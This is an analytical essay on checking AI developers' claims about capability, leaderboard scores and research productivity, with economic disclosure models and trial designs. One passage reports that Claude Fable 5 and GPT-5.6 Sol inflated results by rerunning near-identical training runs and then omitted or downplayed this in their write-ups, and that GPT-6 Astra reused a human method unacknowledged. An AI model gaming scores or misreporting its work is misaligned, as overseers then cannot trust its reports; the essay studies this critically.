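Developers have strong financial reasons to report high figures. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that it could be one of three American companies to go public that year at valuations above $1 trillion. Capability figures influence such valuations. PitchBook gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing its 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on another coding benchmark, though PitchBook gave more weight to the Claude Code product.

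Figures about research speed may matter even more to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's October share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, evidence that Claude speeds up research is also evidence that the plan is working.

Evidence that a model is highly capable can be unwelcome to its developer. Developers' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will manage severe risks, often require stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 developers, found that Anthropic had committed to notify a relevant authority if a model needed more protection than its ASL-2 standard. A high result could therefore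 mean extra work, a delayed release or attention from regulators. This gives a developer some reason to choose a test, threshold or wording that keeps the result below the level that requires stronger protections.

When a firm has reasons to hide both low and high results, its silence is much harder to interpret. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) in which another party is more likely to harm the firm after good news. In some cases the firm publishes only moderate results.

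A version of the earlier example shows why. Suppose everyone knows that each firm has evidence and publishing is free, but a firm takes on duties that cost it 0.6 if outsiders believe it is at 0.8 or above. Firms between about 0.43 and 0.8 publish. Those below 0.43 stay silent because publishing would lower outsiders' estimate of them, and those above 0.8 stay silent to avoid the duties. (If t is the lower cutoff, the average of all silent firms is (t²/2 + 0.18)/(t + 0.2), which equals t at about 0.43.) Outsiders value a silent firm at 0.43, yet nearly a third of silent firms are above 0.8. Proving that the records exist doesn't show which silent firms these are, so someone has to look at the results.

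Thresholds can also remove the incentive to publish. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines cases where the audience has only a few actions to choose from, so it can't respond to every small change in its beliefs. Suppose a regulator imposes safety duties only on systems with an expected capability of at least 0.6, and developers care only about avoiding those duties. If they all stay silent, the regulator expects a capability of 0.5 and imposes no duties, so no developer gains by publishing. If the regulator instead presumed that a silent developer's system met the threshold, every developer with a system below it would have a reason to prove that it was below.

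### Reputation, liability and rivals

Companies publish more bad news than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study which found that voluntary disclosure models couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they wait. Grossman deliberately left out long-term relationships, in which reputation matters, because he wanted to examine the conditions most favorable to concealment.

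Reputation probably restrains AI developers to some extent. Anthropic has published some unflattering test results and warned readers not to take its eightfold rise in code at face value. But a company loses its reputation for candour only if people discover what it left out. Admitting some weaknesses could also make readers less likely to suspect others.

Liability restrains some statements more than others. Anthropic filed its registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets buyers of the shares sue over material misstatements and omissions. This gives a company good reason to list what could go wrong. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the document warns of "existential risk to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, because a long list of possible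 harms needn't include how likely the company thinks any of them are. Shareholder lawsuits are also a poor remedy for figures that are too low, since investors are much more likely to complain about exaggeration.

Grossman suggests another way to use liability when quality is hard to verify. A car buyer can't easily check a car's build quality but can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns. An AI company could similarly refund customers for coding tasks that fail an agreed test. That would support a claim about its product, but a claim about its own research has no obvious equivalent, because no customer sees the failures.

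Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to challenge exaggerated claims. They can test a released model, and their own records give them some idea of which workplace figures are plausible. But they can't see another company's logs, and they may not want to invite questions about their own. If every developer benefits from investors' enthusiasm or light regulation, rivals may also share an interest in leaving a misleading figure unchallenged.

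### Announcing the test before the result

Pre-registration means publishing the plan for a study before its results are known. For an AI evaluation, the plan would name the model, tasks, success rule and publication date. If the developer later published nothing, readers would know that a result was missing. In Dye's model, this moves q, the probability that the developer has a result, close to 1. Pre-registration also prevents a developer from trying several measures and reporting only the best. Medicine adopted trial registers partly because companies had left unfavourable drug trials unpublished.

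AI developers could easily get around a weak rule that evaluations be registered in advance. An internal evaluation may take only hours, so a company could run it privately and register it only if it likes the result. Existing telemetry has the same problem, because analysts can look at the logs before they announce what they will measure. A stronger rule would require developers to register analyses of data that don't exist yet, such as next quarter's sessions, and to list all earlier runs of the same test.

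A fixed reporting schedule removes the choice of when to publish. Anthropic compared the share of research work that Claude led in February 2026 with the share in August. If it had promised in advance to report that share every quarter, using the same rating scale and weights, readers wouldn't need to wonder why it chose those months. If the company had a good reason to change the method, it could publish results from both the old and new methods for one quarter.

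Current commitments are much looser. The 2025 assessment of safety frameworks scored developers between 0% and 77% on transparency about evaluation results. OpenAI, which scored 64%, committed to publish the factors behind its decisions for "major deployments", but what counts as major is open to argument. All 12 developers scored zero on allowing outside evaluators to write reports independently and without suppression, which limits the value of a publication schedule because a company could still remove unfavorable findings.

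Openness about testing can also backfire. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when evidence is costly to gather, transparency about the process lets the sender (here, the developer) commit to gathering less of it. The paper's model assumes that senders can't hide evidence, and the paper acknowledges that transparency might work better where they can. Hidden evidence is a serious concern with AI developers.

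In the earlier example with q = 0.5, a firm with evidence can hide its poor results, so outsiders value it at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.41 for a firm without evidence. Having evidence is therefore worth about 0.17 to the firm. If firms had to publish every result and could prove when they had none, both groups would average 0.5 and a firm would gain nothing by running the test. A rule that only requires firms to publish their results might therefore lead to fewer tests. To avoid this, a customer or regulator would have to require the tests as well as publication of the results.

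## Repeating developers' tests from outside

Developers rarely have to publish every result, but outsiders can check some claims by running the tests themselves. To repeat a test, they need to know how the developer ran it, and published documents often leave that out.

### What published documents allow

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) examined whether readers could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury assessed 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

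Anthropic's figures have similar problems. The company could explain what it means by "the typical engineer" without revealing anything confidential, but outsiders would need the starting code to repeat its 52-fold speedup.

Chaudhury's sample is small. *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit by Mahule that used a different standard, rated 412 claims from evaluation reports and model cards (the documents that accompany released models). It found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Only 26.3% of safety claims were well supported.

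Published results often omit even basic settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so most published scores have no second measurement to compare them with.

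### When both sides run the same test

Where a second measurement exists, it can be reassuring. Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It chose one model from each of eight developers and calculated

z = (reported score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

A value beyond about ±1.96 would have counted as a significant difference. For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or 0.55.

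| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −1.00 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, which is good evidence against large exaggerations. A gap had to reach roughly four to six points to be significant, so the comparison could miss smaller ones. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's. (For Mistral, Epoch used a third party's score that the company had endorsed.) On average, the seven scores exceeded Epoch's by 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

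Agreement on GPQA is weak evidence about unpublished tests. A developer that inflated its GPQA score could expect someone to notice, because anyone can run the test. That risk is absent when only the developer can run a test. Even on public tests, reported scores often differ. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups where several organizations had reported a result. GPQA results may be unusually easy to reproduce because each question stands alone and the model only has to choose an answer.

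Repeating a test also repeats its faults. If a model saw the questions during training, the developer's score and the outsider's will both be too high. Faults in public benchmarks seem common. Epoch AI reviewed eight of them and rated one as verified and three as flawed, but lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### The best of many attempts

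An accurate score can also mislead if the developer tried many times and published the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into scores, and a model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52% of their contests.

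The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, they also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

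How much could Meta have gained by luck alone? Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good, and that each score is the true level plus independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that every score falls less than z standard deviations above the true level is

Φ(z)²⁷

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. At z = 2 this is about 0.54. A single variant would score more than 2σ too high only about 2% of the time, but the best of 27 would do so 46% of the time. On average, the best of 27 scores about 2σ above its true level.

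The value of σ depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Their margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that testing 50 models with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which implies a σ of about 5.

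| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Points if σ = 11 | Points if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. Their main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. The operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. If a company tests 20 versions and releases one that really is better, that version should score higher. This objection is largely right. At the noise levels in the table, luck would add only about 9 to 21 points with 20 variants, so most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences.

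But a variant can be better at winning votes without being more capable in general. When Singh and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of Arena data, the models' win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena answers that the related test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard.

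The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew they could test variants privately. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can submit as many variants as capacity allows.

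LMArena also points out that the effect of luck fades as votes arrive after release, but this takes time. If the winning variant's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will cut the excess to about 5 points. In its reply, LMArena said that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove the excess immediately.

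A private evaluation gets no new votes to correct a lucky score, but an outsider can correct it by rerunning the test on the released model, because the lucky noise from the original run won't carry over. If nobody can rerun the test, the number of attempts matters, and only the developer knows it. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, suggest asking how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive.

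The simplest correction is to multiply the probability of getting a lead by luck in one attempt by the number of attempts. Luck produces a lead of two standard errors about 2.3% of the time, so the corrected probability stays below the usual 5% limit for only two attempts. For a lead of three standard errors, it stays below the limit for up to 37 attempts. This correction can be too strict, because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the cases Yang and Chen considered, 27 related variants needed the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

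Many leaderboard leads are too small to show that one model is better, even if the developer made only one attempt and so hid none. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public leaderboard and found that 391 of the leads lacked statistical support on that assumption.

### The same model in a different setup

Two honest evaluators can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores if they use different harnesses. A model needs a harness to play a game or write software. This program gives the model its task, carries out its actions and stores what it needs to remember. *ARC Prize 2026* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, when it used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% when it used the standard one (Faisal, 2026).

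The standard and adapted harnesses differ mainly in memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, scored 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest reasoning setting and 98.6% with the adapted one. The gap was wider at the medium setting, where it scored 38.6% and 98.4%.

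OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before either model came out, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. That seems reasonable for a customer who can turn on the same settings. But the opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without the 62.7%. Constantin's headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), instead overstates the harness's role, because the harness didn't solve the puzzles by itself.

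The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. That result is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the 100% score is more useful for judging how much GPT-6.2 Astra can do. An outsider who used the standard harness might wrongly accuse OpenAI of exaggerating its score, or might underestimate a dangerous capability. When the test is unpublished, readers may not know which harness the developer used.

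### An outside test of research ability

Outsiders who can't repeat an internal evaluation can sometimes build their own test of the same ability. OpenAI supported its claims about GPT-5.6 Sol's research ability partly with an internal benchmark, on which the model scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI's description of the benchmark, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, lists real research tasks such as debugging, running experiments and improving another model. Without seeing the tasks, a reader can't tell how much better at research a model with a 16.2-point higher score is.

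Epoch AI ran a more demanding test of whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each to develop a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

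GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' own write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. This is the same best-of-many problem as on Chatbot Arena, except that the models created it themselves. Their transcripts show that they recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing,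 and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were.

Epoch AI could correct these results because it had the transcripts and could examine the training runs. A reader with only the write-ups would have had little reason to doubt the results. So if a developer lets its models summarize their own research, someone needs to check the summaries against the underlying runs before the developer uses them as evidence of progress.

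The test covers only one invention, and a model might do better on another. Its result is consistent with OpenAI's benchmark, because a model can become much better at debugging and running experiments without being able to invent a new method. But the result counts against reading the 16.2-point rise as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could do a whole research project alone. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most benchmarks of research ability cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

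Tests like this also go out of date. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, developers had released newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning it. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully matched the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea is difficult too. But their scores do not measure invention, so Epoch AI would need a new target for each generation of models.

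### Models and tasks out of reach

Outside testers depend on developers for access to anything unreleased, and sometimes for permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the model and its full reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. R&D World reported that the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, after METR discarded some of the runs. Even with its access to the model, METR did not consider the number a robust measurement.

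Outsiders may also test the wrong version of a model. Singh and colleagues note that the version on Chatbot Arena may differ from the one the developer sells under the same name. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer reported may therefore have found an exaggeration or tested a different version.

Unpublished tasks, such as the code in Anthropic's speedup test, are a separate obstacle. A developer could let an outside group run such a test without publishing it, and cryptographic proofs might eventually confirm a result without revealing the questions. Even with full access to the released models, an outsider would have no test to rerun for measures built from a company's own records, such as Anthropic's internal capability index.

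## Testing productivity claims with trials and surveys

A company's logs record what people did with AI but not what they would have done without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Anyone who wants to know the productivity uplift therefore has to measure it in a trial or estimate it.

### What the logs leave out

Two habits of users make it hard to infer from logs what would have happened without AI. People tend to give AI the tasks where they expect it to help. They also take on extra work that AI has made easy enough to be worth doing, such as the minor fixes in Anthropic's records.

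METR (2026) shows how much the extra work matters with the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of code changes, so the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes a day instead of four of each. The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies somewhere between, and is 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes.

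The range widens as AI gets faster. If a code change once took five hours and now takes one, the same method gives an uplift of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. In general,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

as long as people divide their time sensibly. Logs contain the new tasks, so estimates from logs tend towards the top of the range. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it cheap.

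METR applies this reasoning to Anthropic researchers' estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. The researchers combined the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11%, with a fivefold time saving taken from chats. METR accepts that Claude may translate a pasted paragraph five times faster, but doubts that it speeds up the rest of a translator's work by the same factor.

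### METR's 2025 trial

A randomized trial supplies the missing comparison by randomly assigning when people may use AI. METR ran one with the AI tools available from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

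Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

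METR had the developers define the tasks before the coin flip because AI can inflate other measures of output. A developer using AI may write longer code for the same feature, or split one change into several. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, which would have looked like a large gain to anyone counting lines.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the analysis corrects for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

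Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Cheating was unlikely to be the cause, since the researchers found only three cases in 54 recordings.

The 19% slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved enormously, but the developers' mistaken belief is still relevant. They had just done the work themselves and still thought AI had sped them up, so a company's staff could also misjudge their own speedup. More experience with AI may have made people better judges, but a company that relies on a survey should provide evidence of that improvement.

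### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new group. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but regards its data as very weak evidence of its size.

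The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A participant in the 2025 trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had also held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

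A trial can miss most of AI's effect on productivity if a developer withholds even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.1, or by about 30%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show a cut of only 10%.

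Timing the work also became harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but it can't replace a measurement, because the developers in the 2025 trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

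### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR also tried a cheaper method that needs no one to give up AI. It took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026 and calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The numerator is a model's estimate, based on a condensed version of each transcript, of how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. The model was instructed not to credit failed work or time spent setting up agents. For the denominator, METR counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. Half an hour spent reading Claude's code without typing a message would therefore not count, which could make the saving look larger.

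The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on real uplift, and its checks support that caution. It compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. The two usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, but the judge's estimate was higher in most cases. Their correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, which shows that the judge can tell long tasks from short ones. It doesn't rule out consistent overestimation, because doubling every one of the judge's estimates would leave the correlation unchanged.

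Several staff members also estimated their own speedup for a few days, and every estimate was below the calculated factor. If people still overestimate how much AI helps them, as they did in 2025, the judge's error was even larger than the gap between these figures.

Even with a perfect judge, the estimates would include work that people wouldn't have done without AI. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight code changes. If that work had no value, a factor of 10 would fall to about 5.3. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5.

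The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between one and about one and a half. Running agents in parallel may be a real advantage that METR's trials missed by having people do one task at a time, but it may also produce more low-value work. METR suggests testing the transcript method against a randomized trial to show how much to discount the method's results. An AI company could do this with far more transcripts than METR had.

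### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheaper still, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but smaller in value. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains in value of any subgroup, and METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made them more cautious. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

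Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work.

Companies also use staff surveys to argue that a model is not too capable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

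METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who saw a 45% chance and employees who saw almost none would have given the same answer. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged employees towards saying the model was less capable.

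The sample was also small. If a tenth of all research staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19).

Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, so the follow-up could lower that number but not raise it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR criticized Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

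METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. For the survey, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

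### From eight times the code to research uplift

Kwa estimates that eight times as much code implies about 2.8 times as much research output. The estimate depends on how researchers divide their time, not on anyone's opinion. The simple formula, M^β, assumes a particular relationship between coding and the rest of research, such as planning experiments. Kwa also tested other relationships by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At σ = 0, extra code can't make up for that shortage at all.

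Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time to get the most research done, uplift U satisfies

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ · U^(1−σ)

Outsiders know neither g nor σ, but an eightfold rise in code (M = 8) limits which pairs of values are possible. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding as they get faster at it, so producing eight times as much code takes an extremely large speedup. A smaller speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers will then spend more time coding. The table gives Kwa's results for people who spent half their time coding before AI.

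| Elasticity (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Uplift hardly changes from row to row, partly by coincidence. The effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is close to e² (about 7.4), and M here is 8. Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding.

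The most serious objections concern padding and barely useful code. On padding, Kwa replies that output per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times. Padding could explain that later rise only if code had become much wordier within months. But Kwa concedes that researchers too busy to read their code may let it grow. The two problems also compound. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of what remains after removing the padding is worthless, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and uplift to about 1.6.

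Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time rationally, but they may write more code because it has become fun or because their employer counts it. A change in who counts as a contributor could also distort the average, since Anthropic divides by everyone who wrote code in the past 12 months. If occasional contributors stopped writing code, output per person would rise without anyone working faster. Kwa thinks this is unlikely, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the number of contributors.

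The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether extra code leads to a similar amount of extra finished work. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, using public activity and Microsoft's private records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison group because many were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

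The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, as a multiple of output before adoption.

| Measure | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5× |
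| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers also published more new apps in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

These results are a reason for caution about inferring uplift from lines of code. For someone who spent half their time coding, Kwa's formula would convert a 17.3-fold rise in lines into an uplift of about 4.2, compared with a 1.3-fold rise in releases. Releases are an imperfect measure of value, since one may contain more improvements than another, but the gap is very large.

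Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, such as people having to review code before release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. With that elasticity, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of about 2.5 only if AI makes coding about 270 times faster and researchers now spend 1.5% of their time on coding, which is hard to believe. If the elasticity at Anthropic is near 0.25, some of the eightfold rise is probably padding or low-value work.

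It may not be near 0.25, because the two elasticities describe different things. Kwa's is between coding and the rest of research, while the one from Demirer and colleagues is between stages of producing software. A researcher can run an experiment without releasing a product. The GitHub figures also exclude internal company software and weight occasional contributors the same as full-time programmers. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who probably resemble Anthropic's staff more closely.

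The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so as they started a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters' commits rose by 23% in the long run. Commits rose by much more, 109%, with AI agents that work alongside a developer. But releases rose by only 30%, and a similar bias could account for much of that rise if it affected releases too.

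### Designs that would settle an uplift claim

A company could run the most convincing test by randomly choosing which employees get a new model first. METR had to recruit volunteers, who could refuse to work without AI. An employer can assign access as part of the job, and nobody has to give up AI because the comparison group can keep using the previous model. This would measure the uplift from one upgrade. To estimate the total, the company could repeat the trial with each new model and multiply the results. For example, four upgrades that each added 20% would roughly double output if the gains lasted and built on one another.

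Large effects need surprisingly few people. Suppose that output over three months varies among comparable employees with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of u, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 4 / (ln u)²

people. That is roughly 8 people per group for a doubling and 120 for a 20% gain. Real trials would need more, because colleagues share code and review one another's work. A company would probably have to assign whole teams to each group to stop the benefits from spreading to the comparison group.

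A staggered rollout is a less disruptive alternative. The company gives the model to teams in random order over several weeks, until every team has it, and compares the teams that have it with those still waiting. Companies often release tools in stages anyway, so randomizing the order would take little extra work.

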